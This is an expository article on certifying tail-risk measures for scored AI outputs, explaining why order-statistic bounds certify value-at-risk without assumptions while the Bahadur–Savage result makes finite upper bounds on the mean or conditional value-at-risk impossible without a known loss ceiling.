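# Why certifying conditional value-at-risk needs bounded losses while quantile bounds do not

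## Losses, quantiles and tail averages

Value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) summarise how bad the worst outcomes of an uncertain process are. VaR is a cut-off that losses exceed only rarely. CVaR is the average loss over the worst few percent of cases. Both are standard in finance, and AI researchers now use them because a system that answers almost every request well can still do most of its harm in a handful of answers. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the CVaR of a deployed language model as the expected severity of its most harmful outputs.

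A developer never knows VaR or CVaR exactly and has only a sample of outputs, each scored for harm. From that sample, the developer can compute an upper limit on VaR that is very probably correct, without assuming anything about how large losses can get. Computing such a limit for CVaR, or even for the average loss, also requires some limit on the tail that comes from outside the data. Both facts follow quite directly from the definitions.

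### The loss and its quantiles

A loss, X, is a number for how bad one output or episode is, with larger meaning worse. It could be a toxicity score, a repair bill or a count of leaked records. Outputs vary, so X is random, and its distribution function F(x) = P(X ≤ x) gives the probability that a loss comes out at x or lower. Reading F backwards gives the quantile function:

Q(p) = the smallest x with F(x) ≥ p

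Q(0.5) is the median loss, and Q(0.99) is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 99%. VaR at level β is Q(β). *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) lists 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual levels.

VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond its cut-off are. For example, multiplying every loss above Q(0.99) by a thousand does not change Q(0.99). In the later paper *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) criticize VaR for giving "no handle on the extent of the losses" beyond the cut-off.

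In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for admitting requests to a GPU batch. The loss was the cost of the new rule minus the cost of the old first-come, first-served rule on the same stream of requests. When the model aimed for the lowest average loss, its rules beat the old one by 29.8% on average but did 9.2% worse over the worst 5% of streams. When it aimed for the lowest 95th percentile, its rules did 4.1% better than the old one over the worst 5% of streams. When it aimed for the lowest average over the worst 5%, they did 6.0% better. These last two objectives gave the same overall gain of 12.3%, but results varied much less between runs with the tail average. There were only five runs per objective, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is what one would expect from the definitions.

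### Conditional value-at-risk in two forms

CVaR at level β is the average of all the quantiles from level β up to level 1:

CVaR(β) = 1/(1−β) × ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from β to 1

CVaR is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. People often describe it as the average loss given that the loss is at or above VaR, which is correct when no single value has positive probability but can be wrong for severity scores, which tend to be whole numbers. Suppose 98% of outputs score 0, 1.5% score 4 and 0.5% score 10. Then Q(0.99) = 4. The worst 1% of outputs consists of the 0.5% that score 10 and another 0.5% that score 4, so CVaR at 0.99 is 7. The average of all losses at or above 4 is only 5.5, because it includes all the outputs that score 4. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) count only enough of the probability at VaR to fill the worst 1−β share. *SHARP* (2026), a method for scoring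 language models' answers for social harm, uses the average of all losses at or above VaR, which can be too low when scores tie at the cut-off.

The other form of CVaR is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula:

CVaR(β) = the minimum over t of t + E[(X−t)+]/(1−β)

Here E means the average over the distribution, and (X−t)+ is the amount by which X exceeds t, or zero if it does not. It is not obvious that this equals an average of quantiles, but the proof is short. Drawing a loss at random is the same as drawing a level p uniformly between 0 and 1 and reading off Q(p), so E[(X−t)+] is the average of (Q(p)−t)+ over all levels. For levels above β, that quantity is at least Q(p)−t. For levels below β, it is at least zero. Adding these up gives E[(X−t)+] ≥ (1−β)(CVaR(β)−t), which rearranges to

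t + E[(X−t)+]/(1−β) ≥ CVaR(β) for every t.

At t = Q(β) both inequalities become equalities, so the minimum equals CVaR. In the example with scores 0, 4 and 10, setting t = 4 gives 4 + (0.005 × 6)/0.01 = 7, as before.

The formula is useful because it turns a tail average into an ordinary average, that of (X−t)+, and statisticians have many tools for ordinary averages. A badly chosen t still gives a valid upper bound, because it can only make the result too high.

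CVaR is never below VaR, since it averages the quantiles at level β and above. It is strictly higher unless the probability of a loss above VaR is zero (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002). CVaR is also never below the mean, because Q(p) cannot fall as p rises, so its average over levels from β up is at least its average over all levels. At β = 0 the two averages are the same, and CVaR equals the mean. (In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, setting β = 0 leaves the average of max(X, t), which falls to the mean as t decreases.) As β approaches 1, CVaR approaches the largest possible loss (Rockafellar, 2007, *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*).

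An upper bound on CVaR is therefore also an upper bound on the mean. Karimi and colleagues use this to conclude that if the CVaR of their cost difference is below zero, the new rule must also be better on average. It also follows that if no method can bound the mean from above without assumptions, no method can bound CVaR from above without them either.

CVaR can also be infinite when VaR is finite. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, uses a loss whose probability of exceeding x is 1/(x+2), for any x above −1. Its quantile function is Q(p) = 1/(1−p) − 2, so its VaR at 0.99 is 98. Its CVaR at 0.99 is infinite, because the average of 1/(1−p) over the levels from 0.99 to 1 is infinite. Distributions like this, where extreme values are common enough that high moments or even the mean may be infinite, are called heavy-tailed.

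### One family of weighted quantiles

The mean, VaR and CVaR all have the same structure. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, write each of them as a weighted average of quantiles:

R = ∫ ψ(p) Q(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

The weight ψ(p) is never negative and integrates to 1. Choosing a risk measure from this family means choosing how much weight to give each quantile level.

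| Risk measure | Weight ψ(p) | Levels that count |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere | 0 to 1 |
| VaR at level β | all of it on the single level β | β only |
| CVaR at level β | 1/(1−β) from β upwards, 0 below | β to 1 |
| Average of quantiles over an interval | 1/(b−a) between a and b, 0 elsewhere | a to b |

Snell and colleagues suggest the interval average for cases where it is unclear which cut-off to use. In the table, the weight for the mean and CVaR extends to level 1, which is the important property for certification. The weight for VaR stops at β, and the weight for an interval average stops at b, which can be below 1.

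A risk measure that leaves out the top levels must fail at least one standard requirement. Risk theorists generally want a measure to be subadditive, meaning that the risk of two losses together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. VaR is not subadditive. Two independent copies of Tasche's heavy-tailed loss each have a VaR of 98 at level 0.99, but their sum has a VaR of about 203. Tasche proved that, for bounded losses, the measures that satisfy subadditivity and a few other standard requirements are exactly those whose weight never decreases as p rises, possibly with an extra share placed on the maximum loss. A weight that never decreases and integrates to 1 must be positive right up to the top, so every measure that meets these requirements depends on the most extreme losses.

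### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is an upper bound on the true risk R, computed from a sample, that holds with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is the allowed probability that the bound is wrong. The true risk is fixed but unknown, and only the sample is random. If many developers each drew their own sample and ran the same procedure with δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty should get a bound below R. A certificate is distribution-free if this guarantee holds for every loss distribution in a very wide class, at the developer's actual sample size and not only as the sample grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2025) distinguishes such high-probability bounds from guarantees that hold on average over samples, which are weaker in that they do not limit how often an individual sample leads to a bad result.

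As a running example, suppose a developer draws 1,000 outputs at random from an AI system's traffic and scores each for harm. These scores are the calibration sample, ranked X(1) ≤ ... ≤ X(1000). The largest, X(1000), is 10. The developer wants to certify the risk at β = 0.99, which corresponds to the worst 1% of outputs, with δ = 0.05.

That risk is easy to estimate, but an estimate does not certify that the true risk is no higher. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) gives the standard estimators, which here take the tenth-largest loss as the VaR and the average of the ten largest as the CVaR. The figures that *SHARP* reports for language models are estimates in this sense. If the losses have a continuous distribution, a binomial calculation shows that the tenth-largest of 1,000 falls below the true 0.99 quantile in about 46% of samples. The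 CVaR estimate is also an average of observed losses, so it cannot exceed 10, no matter how bad the outputs missing from the sample are.

The calibration sample must be independent of the choices that produced the system, because a system picked for doing well on certain data will look better on those data than it is. Karimi and colleagues let a language model search for rules on one set of workloads, then computed the bound on fresh ones. At 99% confidence, 24 of 35 search runs produced a rule they could certify as an improvement. If a developer wants to use the same sample to choose among m candidate systems, Snell and colleagues propose certifying each at δ/m.

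The sample must also come from the distribution that the certificate is about, because more data cannot correct a mismatch. Mansouri (2026) gives an example in *Hidden Tails*. Suppose records reveal the true yes-or-no outcome for only 25% of a population, and half of the recorded outcomes are yes. One predictor always answers no, another always answers yes, and each wrong answer has a loss of 1. Both predictors have the same distribution of losses on the records. Yet if every hidden outcome is no, the CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.25 for the first predictor and 1 for the second, and if every hidden outcome is yes, the values are reversed. More records of the same kind would not show which predictor is riskier. The outputs of an AI system that users choose to report are a similarly selected sample. Traffic also changes over time. Chen and colleagues propose a method that continually adjusts a system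 as losses arrive, so that its realised CVaR approaches a target even under drift, although they too assume that losses lie in a known range.

### A warning about notation

Authors use the "level" of a VaR or CVaR in two ways. For Rockafellar and Uryasev, Snell and colleagues, and most of the others above, it is the share of outcomes below the tail, so the worst 1% has level 0.99. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses it for the share in the tail, so the worst 1% has level 0.01. The A% in the "Expected A% Shortfall" of the finance paper *Expected Shortfall* is also the share in the tail. Symbols vary too, with Mansouri writing β for the tail's share and Yeh and colleagues writing δ for the CVaR level. Some finance papers, including Tasche's, count profits as positive, so the worst outcomes are the lowest numbers.

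From here on, larger losses are worse, β is the share of outcomes below the tail, and δ refers only to the probability that a certificate is wrong.

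## How one ranked loss bounds a quantile

To certify a quantile, the developer ranks the losses in the calibration sample and reports one of the largest. The rank of the reported loss depends on n, β and δ but not on the losses themselves.

### Counting the losses below the quantile

Suppose for now that the losses have a continuous distribution. Then each of the n losses in the sample falls below the true quantile Q(β) with probability β, independently of the rest. The number of losses below Q(β) therefore follows a binomial distribution, and Bin(n, β) denotes a random variable with that distribution.

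The k-th smallest loss, X(k), is at least Q(β) exactly when no more than k−1 losses fall below Q(β). Therefore

P(X(k) ≥ Q(β)) = P(Bin(n, β) ≤ k−1)

Every term on the right-hand side is known. The probability increases with k, so the developer chooses the smallest k that makes it at least 1−δ and uses X(k) as the certificate.

In the running example, with 1,000 losses, β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the number of losses at or above Q(0.99) is Bin(1000, 0.01), which is 10 on average. The fifth-largest loss, X(996), is below Q(0.99) only if four or fewer losses reach the quantile. The probabilities of exactly 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.00004, 0.0004, 0.0022, 0.0074 and 0.0186, which add up to about 0.029, so the fifth-largest loss is a valid bound with probability 97.1%. The sixth-largest would be too low with probability 6.6%, which exceeds δ. The tenth-largest is too low in about 46% of samples, but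 moving up five ranks is enough to get a certificate.

The developer has to choose the rank before looking at the losses. If they see that the fifth-largest loss is unusually large and report the sixth-largest instead, the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

Statisticians call such a bound a tolerance limit, and the method goes back to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks. Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026) explain in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* that a one-sided tolerance limit is the same as an upper confidence bound on a quantile, because a number is at or above Q(β) exactly when at least a share β of all losses lie at or below it.

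Nuclear engineers have relied on the method since the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). An engineer simulates a reactor accident many times with randomly varied inputs and takes one of the highest results as a bound on, for example, the 95th percentile of the peak fuel temperature. *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, from the technical adviser to France's nuclear regulator, calls this the standard approach and notes that it needs only 59 runs. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation.

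### Why the size of the losses does not matter

The argument uses only whether each loss falls below Q(β), so a loss just above the quantile counts exactly as much as one a million times larger. *X-Armed Bandits* (Torossian, Garivier and Picheny, 2019), a paper on optimizing noisy functions, derives its quantile bounds from the same yes-or-no outcomes.

The certificate therefore remains valid under any continuous increasing transformation of the loss. Suppose the developer replaces every repair bill with its logarithm. The ranking stays the same, the true quantile becomes log Q(β), and the certificate becomes log X(k). The new bound is correct in exactly the samples where the old one was. Averages lack this property because the average of the logarithms is generally not the logarithm of the average, and increasing the largest loss in a sample can raise the sample's average by any amount.

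The bound holds even if the mean is infinite. Tasche's heavy-tailed loss has an infinite mean and a 0.99 quantile of 98, and the fifth-largest of 1,000 losses drawn from it is at least 98 with the same 97.1% probability as before.

The formula needs continuity only to hold with equality. With whole-number severity scores, many losses may tie at the quantile. Jang and Candès (2023) give the argument for an arbitrary distribution in *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression*. Q(β) is the smallest value at which F reaches β, so the probability of a loss strictly below Q(β) is at most β. If it is less than β, fewer losses tend to fall below the quantile, so X(k) is more likely to reach it. The formula then gives a lower bound on the probability instead of its exact value.

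The effect can be large. In the earlier example, 98% of outputs score 0, 1.5% score 4 and 0.5% score 10, so Q(0.99) is 4. The fifth-largest of 1,000 scores falls below 4 only if four or fewer outputs score 4 or more. That happens in about 1.5 of every 100,000 such samples, compared with 2,900 for a continuous loss.

Even for a continuous loss, the bound has some slack, because ranks are whole numbers and no rank in the running example gives exactly 95%. Jang and Candès note that randomization can remove this slack. Here the developer would report the sixth-largest loss with probability 57% and the fifth-largest otherwise. But a safety certificate that depends on a random draw would be hard to defend, and most people would accept 97.1%.

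### Valid bounds can be loose

The argument so far does not bound how far the certificate lies above the true quantile. Each loss corresponds to a uniformly drawn level. For the fifth-largest of 1,000 losses, that level averages 0.995 and is between about 0.991 and 0.998 in 90% of samples. These levels are the same for every distribution, but the corresponding losses are not. For an exponential loss with mean 1, the range is 4.7 to 6.2, and the true 0.99 quantile is 4.6. For Tasche's loss, the range is about 108 to about 505, and the true quantile is 98.

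Pourmohamad and colleagues measured the same contrast in simulations. They drew 1,000 samples of 230 losses from each of four distributions and used the largest loss in each sample to bound the 0.99 quantile at 90% confidence.

| Distribution of losses | True 0.99 quantile | Average bound | Samples in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.33 | 2.78 | 89.9% |
| Gamma, moderately skewed | 6.64 | 8.24 | 89.4% |
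| Pareto, heavy-tailed | 10.0 | 24.8 | 90.2% |
| Mixture of a narrow and a wide normal | 12.8 | 20.3 | 89.8% |

The bound held about equally often in every row (theory gives 90.1%), but for the Pareto losses it averaged about two and a half times the true quantile. The paper's own method, which uses the whole sample, lowered that average to 17.1 and still held in 89.3% of samples. However, its guarantee is a large-sample one and requires a positive density at the quantile. A competing Bayesian method that assumes a particular shape for the losses gave an average bound of 12.4, but its bound held in only 69.4% of samples.

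The density near the quantile determines the precision. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, prove this for the usual estimate of VaR when the distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing. For any error ε,

P(|estimate − VaR| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ncε²)

In their proof, the constant c is essentially the square of the lowest loss density within ε of VaR. If that density is halved, the developer needs four times as many losses for the same accuracy. The inequality assumes nothing about losses further out, whereas their CVaR result requires a light tail.

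A developer cannot use this inequality as a certificate because c is unknown. The binomial bound avoids this problem because it does not use the density. *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* (2026) shows both approaches for the median. The interval between two ranked observations is valid at any sample size without a density estimate, while the usual standard error, 1/(2√n f), requires a good estimate of f, the density at the median.

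For some distributions, the certificate stays imprecise however many losses the developer collects. Suppose a loss is 0 with probability exactly 0.99 and 1,000 otherwise, so Q(0.99) is 0. The rule picks a rank so that, in at least 95% of samples, the loss at that rank is among the worst 1% of the distribution. Here those losses are all 1,000, so the developer will report 1,000 in at least 95% of samples, which is a valid bound but useless as a description of the quantile.

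Jang and Candès give conditions that rule this out. Their interval for a quantile shrinks to a point as the sample grows if F rises on both sides of the quantile, or if F jumps past β there. In the example above, the jump does not carry F past β. The second case occurred in their Californian house-price data, which record every home worth more than $500,000 as $500,001. Around one Los Angeles university, so many homes were above the limit that the interval for the median recorded price was the single point $500,001, though this did not show precisely what the homes were worth.

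The main complaint about the method in nuclear safety is also about imprecision. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, drew 1,000 samples of 59 losses from a lognormal distribution and took the largest loss in each as a bound on the 0.95 quantile, which is about 27.7. The bound held in about 940 samples, close to the 952 that theory predicts, but the bounds ranged from 22 to 132. Pál and Makai consider it unacceptable in a safety procedure that an analyst who repeats the exercise has an even chance of getting a higher bound the second time.

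The objection is fair, but it does not count against the guarantee, which held. Using a lower-ranked loss from a larger sample makes the bound vary less. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested this on losses whose true 0.99 quantile was 2.33. Bounding that quantile at 95% confidence takes 299 losses if the bound is the largest loss, 473 if it is the second-largest, 628 for the third, 773 for the fourth and 913 for the fifth. The largest of 299 gave a bound of 2.87, and the fifth-largest of 913 gave 2.58. For the 0.95 quantile in their own reactor calculations, they recommended the fourth-largest of 153 runs over the largest of 59.

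### When even the largest loss is too low

The sample maximum is the highest bound that ranking can offer. It falls below Q(β) only if all n losses do, which has probability βⁿ for a continuous loss. The maximum is therefore a valid certificate only if βⁿ ≤ δ, or equivalently

β ≤ δ^(1/n)

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln β. With δ = 0.05, the developer needs 59 losses to certify the 0.95 quantile, 299 for the 0.99 quantile and 2,995 for the 0.999 quantile. Reducing the tail probability 1 − β tenfold requires about ten times as many losses.

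Extra confidence requires much less additional data. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Lehmann and Paromau, 2025) tabulates minimum sample sizes for exact intervals, and for the 0.99 quantile it lists 230 at 90% confidence, 299 at 95% and 459 at 99%. The paper studies how much a model's accuracy or error varies when engineers repeat its training, so each observation requires a full training run. Lehmann and Paromau conclude that 20 or fewer runs can give exact intervals only for quantiles near the middle of the distribution.

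Rougher formulas need far more data. Snell and colleagues give an alternative rule based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the sample's distribution function and the true one at every level at once. Their rule takes k as n(β + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))), rounded up. In the running example, k is 1,029 but there are only 1,000 losses, so the rule gives no bound. It would need about 15,000 losses to certify the 0.99 quantile, because it covers every level, which is useful for other purposes but unnecessary for bounding a single quantile.

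For 1,000 losses, δ^(1/n) is about 0.997, which is the highest quantile level the developer can certify. If they used the largest loss as a bound on the 0.999 quantile of a continuous loss, the bound would be too low in 37% of samples.

No method can give a finite upper bound on the 0.999 quantile with 95% confidence from 1,000 losses if losses can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a loss is 0 with probability 0.998 and a positive number M otherwise, so that the 0.999 quantile is M. In 13.5% of samples, all 1,000 losses are 0. M could be larger than any finite bound a method reports for those samples, and the method would then be wrong more often than the permitted 5%. The same argument applies whenever the quantile level β exceeds δ^(1/n), where δ is the permitted error rate and n is the number of losses.

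Jang and Candès deal with this by treating infinity as an extra, highest-ranked loss. With only four observations, for example, their 90% interval for the median is the entire real line. A developer who knows a ceiling B that the loss can never exceed can use B in place of infinity. The certificate is then finite, but it equals B and does not depend on the sample. A quantile bound can therefore be finite without an assumption about the largest possible loss only up to level δ^(1/n).

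### What the bound leaves out

Suppose the fifth-largest of the 1,000 scores is 7. The developer can then certify that no more than 1% of outputs score above 7. This limits how often bad outputs occur, but not how severe they are.

When regulators have set a limit on the loss in advance and only the frequency of exceeding it matters, Pál and Makai suggest counting the runs that stay below the limit and using the binomial distribution to bound the true share. With 100 runs, at least 99 must stay below the limit to conclude, at 95% confidence, that at least 95% of all possible runs would. This is the same calculation as before, except that the loss is fixed and the quantile level is unknown.

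Neither version protects against rare disasters. Pál and Makai propose a test case in which 1% of a device's possible states break the safety limit. An analyst who makes 59 runs has a 55% chance of missing all of those states and certifying a 0.95 quantile below the limit. The certificate is correct, because 99% of the states are safe.

Two imaginary AI systems can receive much the same certificate even though their CVaRs differ greatly. In both, 99.95% of outputs have scores spread evenly between 0 and 5. The remaining 0.05% score 10 in the first system and 1,000,000 in the second. Both systems have a 0.99 quantile of 4.95. For either system, the fifth-largest score is below 5 in about 99.98% of samples of 1,000 outputs, so the developer would issue much the same certificate for both. But the CVaR at level 0.99 is 5.2 for the first system and about 50,005 for the second. In 61% of samples,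 none of the rare outputs appears, so the scores give no information about which system produced them.

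## Why the data alone cannot bound a mean or a tail average from above

A sample can miss rare, severe outputs. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no statistical method can solve this problem for the mean, whatever the sample size. Their result carries over to CVaR.

### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

The theorem applies to any class of distributions that meets three conditions:

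- Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
- Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
- Any mixture of two distributions in the class is also in the class.

The theorem applies to any bounded quantity that an analyst computes from the sample, such as a 1 if a test rejects a hypothesis and a 0 if it does not. The expected value of this quantity depends on the distribution of the losses, but neither its highest nor its lowest value over all distributions with mean m (strictly, the supremum and the infimum) depends on m. Even an analyst who knew that the mean was either 1 or 1,000,000 could not reliably determine which from the sample.

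Tests of the mean are therefore useless over such a class. If a test wrongly rejects the hypothesis that the mean is zero in at most 5% of samples, it also rejects in at most 5% of samples when the mean is a million. An upper bound U has the same problem. If the true mean is at most U with probability at least 95% under every distribution in the class, then any other number, such as a trillion, is also at most U with probability at least 95% under every distribution in the class.

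Bahadur and Savage's theorem also covers sampling plans in which the analyst decides after each observation whether to take another. It therefore still applies if a developer collects data until the results look stable.

### A direct proof for certificates

The second condition requires distributions with negative means, which do not exist if losses cannot be negative. A short direct proof covers that case too. Let U be a certificate for the mean, so that U is at least the true mean with probability at least 1−δ for every distribution with a finite mean. Take any such distribution F and build a new one, G, by mixing in a rare loss of size M:

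G = a draw from F with probability 1−ε, and M with probability ε

To draw a loss from G, toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability ε. On heads the loss is M, and on tails it comes from F. With probability (1−ε)ⁿ, all n tosses land tails and the result is an ordinary sample from F. The probability of any event therefore differs between samples from F and samples from G by at most 1−(1−ε)ⁿ, however large M is. The mean has no such protection:

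mean of G = (1−ε) × mean of F + εM

Next, choose any number K and make M so large that the mean of G exceeds K. The certificate has to be valid under G as well, so U exceeds K with probability at least 1−δ when the sample comes from G. When the sample comes from F, that probability can be lower by at most 1−(1−ε)ⁿ:

P(U > K under F) ≥ 1 − δ − [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]

The left-hand side does not depend on ε, and we can bring the term in brackets as close to zero as we like by shrinking ε and increasing M to compensate. Therefore P(U > K under F) must be at least 1−δ. This holds for every K, so **U is infinite with probability at least 1−δ, whatever the true distribution F**, even if every loss is zero under F.

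Without a known upper limit on the loss, any valid method must report infinity with probability at least 1−δ, and a method that ignores the data can achieve exactly that. With δ = 0.05, a developer could report infinity with probability 95% and zero otherwise, and the guarantee would hold for any non-negative loss.

A method that always gives a finite upper bound cannot guarantee any confidence level above zero. Suppose its bound is at most K in 99% of samples from F. If ε is small enough that 99% of samples from G contain no added loss, and M is large enough that the mean of G exceeds K, then the bound is still at most K in at least 98% of samples from G and is therefore too low in all of them. A larger K and a smaller ε bring the method's worst-case confidence arbitrarily close to zero.

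The usual textbook bound, the sample average plus 1.645 standard errors, fails in this way. Suppose a loss is 0 with probability 0.99999 and M otherwise. In 99% of samples of 1,000, every loss is 0. The average and standard error are then 0, so the bound is 0, while the true mean is M/100,000. The bound's nominal confidence is 95%, but here it is correct in at most about 1% of samples.

This is consistent with the law of large numbers. For any fixed distribution with a finite mean, the sample average converges to the true mean, but the number of sampled losses needed to get close depends on the distribution, which the developer does not know.

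### A loss that occurs once in 100,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 5, and the developer again has a sample of 1,000. Now add a loss of size M with probability ε = 0.00001. The sample misses this loss with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.0%.

| Size of the added loss | Mean | CVaR at 0.99 | 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 4.98 | 4.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.51 | 5.97 | 4.95 |
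| 1,000,000 | 12.5 | 1,005 | 4.95 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10,002 | 1,000,005 | 4.95 |

The added loss makes up one thousandth of the worst 1% of outputs, so it raises the CVaR by about M/1,000. It raises the mean by only about M/100,000, so CVaR is a hundred times more sensitive to the loss that the sample misses.

The 0.99 quantile hardly moves. Below M, the new distribution function is 0.99999 times the old one, so the new 0.99 quantile is the old quantile at level 0.99/0.99999, or about 0.99001, whether M is a thousand or a billion. The fifth-largest loss is still a valid certificate for the new quantile, with the same 97.1% probability as before.

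A sample of about 300,000 outputs would include this particular loss at least once 95% of the time. But a loss that occurs once in 100 million outputs would be absent from 99.7% of samples of that size, and it could be a thousand times larger. A larger sample reduces how probable an unseen loss can be, but it does not limit how large that loss can be.

We can reasonably expect that a customer-service chatbot won't cause a billion units of harm once in 100,000 conversations, but that expectation comes from knowledge of what the chatbot can do, not from the 1,000 scores. If the developer can turn this knowledge into a number, such as a ceiling on the loss or a limit on its variance, M can no longer grow without limit and the proof stops working. The expectation is much harder to defend for an agent with access to bank accounts or production servers.

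### Why a finite mean is not enough

Assuming a finite mean does not help. The proof already assumes this, and G has a finite mean whenever F does. Assuming a finite variance or finite higher moments does not help either, because mixing a single finite loss into F cannot make any of them infinite.

Assuming that the loss has a maximum does not help if the developer does not know what it is. If every loss under F is at most 5, then every loss under G is at most the larger of 5 and M, so G is bounded too. The class of all bounded distributions meets all three of Bahadur and Savage's conditions. The developer needs a specific upper bound on the loss, and it must come from outside the sample.

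The developer cannot certify that number from the same data. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists several other quantities to which the argument applies, including the variance, the difference between the mean and the median, and the largest value that the distribution can produce. For each of these, no finite upper bound computed from the data has a guaranteed confidence above zero. A developer who sets a ceiling by adding a safety margin to the sample maximum is still making an assumption about the tail.

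No method can reliably bound the expected squared error of an estimate from above using the data alone, whichever estimator the developer uses. A developer who reports the sample average instead of a certificate therefore still cannot give a reliable upper bound on its expected squared error.

Later statisticians have responded by adding an assumption. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, wanted a confidence interval for the mean that was valid for every distribution and every sample size. Because of the 1956 result, they assumed that all observations lie in a known range, which they took to be 0 to 1. The problem also arises in regression, which estimates a mean that varies with the inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), a textbook, has a section on why a boundedness assumption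 is necessary there.

### From the mean to CVaR

The result for the mean extends to CVaR because CVaR is at least the mean. Any certificate for CVaR is therefore also a certificate for the mean, so it must be infinite with probability at least 1−δ.

The same argument applies to every measure in the weighted-quantile family whose weight ψ(p) never decreases as p rises. Such a measure weights higher quantiles at least as heavily as lower ones, so it is never below the mean. According to Tasche's theorem, these are the measures that meet the standard requirements of risk theory, including subadditivity. A developer who wants a measure that meets those requirements therefore cannot get a finite certificate without an assumption about the tail.

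The data alone can bound a measure from above if it uses only quantiles up to some level below 1. For example, the average of the quantiles between levels 0.99 and 0.997 is at most Q(0.997), and the largest of 1,000 losses is a valid 95% upper bound on that quantile. But this average leaves out the worst 0.3% of outputs, which can be arbitrarily harmful.

### Lower bounds when losses cannot be negative

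The data alone can still bound the mean from below when losses are never negative, as is the case for most measures of harm. A rare large loss raises the mean, so it cannot make a valid lower bound wrong. Only a rare, hugely negative loss could do that.

A single randomly drawn loss X is enough to bound the mean from below. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative loss is at least 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the mean is greater than δX. If a developer draws one repair bill at random and it is $10,000, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the mean bill is more than $500.

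To use a whole sample, the developer can test each candidate value m for the mean. Dividing every loss by m gives x₁, ..., xₙ, and the hypothesis that the mean loss is at most m becomes the hypothesis that the x's have a mean of at most 1. Now imagine a gambler who starts with $1. On each round they keep a share 1−t of their money and stake the remaining share t on a bet that pays x dollars for every dollar staked. After n rounds they have

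(1 + t(x₁−1)) × (1 + t(x₂−1)) × ... × (1 + t(xₙ−1))

If the hypothesis is true, each factor is at most 1 on average. The losses are independent, so the gambler's expected final wealth is at most $1. The wealth is never negative, because no x is below zero and t is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. If it reaches 1/δ, the developer rejects m. The lower bound on the mean is the smallest m that the test does not reject. *A Method of One-Sided Nonparametric Inference for the Mean* (Kaplan, 1987) combines a similar martingale argument with Markov's inequality to get one-sided inference from a few observations.

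### Choosing the stake after seeing the data

The gambler has to fix t in advance, and a poor choice wastes evidence. In 2003, Wang and Zhao studied what happens if the analyst picks the best t afterwards. Their statistic is

T = the minimum over t in [0, 1] of the product of 1/(1 + t(xᵢ−1))

which is 1 divided by the highest wealth that any fixed stake would have produced. It is also a likelihood ratio. It compares how well the data fit the best non-negative distribution with a mean of at most 1 and how well they fit the best non-negative distribution of any kind.

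Choosing the best bet in hindsight normally invalidates a test, because the highest wealth over all t can exceed $1 on average even if the hypothesis is true. Wang and Zhao nevertheless conjectured that T is a valid p-value, meaning it falls to δ or below with probability at most δ when the hypothesis is true. They could prove this only for samples of one or two losses.

Two groups independently proved the conjecture in 2026. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, looked for a function λ that is never negative and depends on all the losses except xᵢ, such that

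δ + the sum over i of λ(the other losses) × (xᵢ − 1)

is at least 1 whenever the test rejects and at least 0 otherwise. Since λ does not depend on xᵢ, and xᵢ is at most 1 on average, each term in the sum has an expected value of at most zero. The whole expression therefore averages at most δ. It is at least 1 whenever the test rejects, so the test can reject with probability at most δ. With a single loss, λ = δ works, the expression becomes δx, and the argument reduces to Markov's inequality. For larger samples, Zhu and Duchi construct λ by letting t rise from zero until the wealth from the other losses reaches 1/δ.

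In *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the losses in every set of k and average the products, for each k from 0 to n. For any t, the gambler's wealth is a weighted average of these n+1 numbers, so the wealth from the best t in hindsight cannot exceed the largest of them. They prove that the largest reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The resulting test is at least as strong as Wang and Zhao's.

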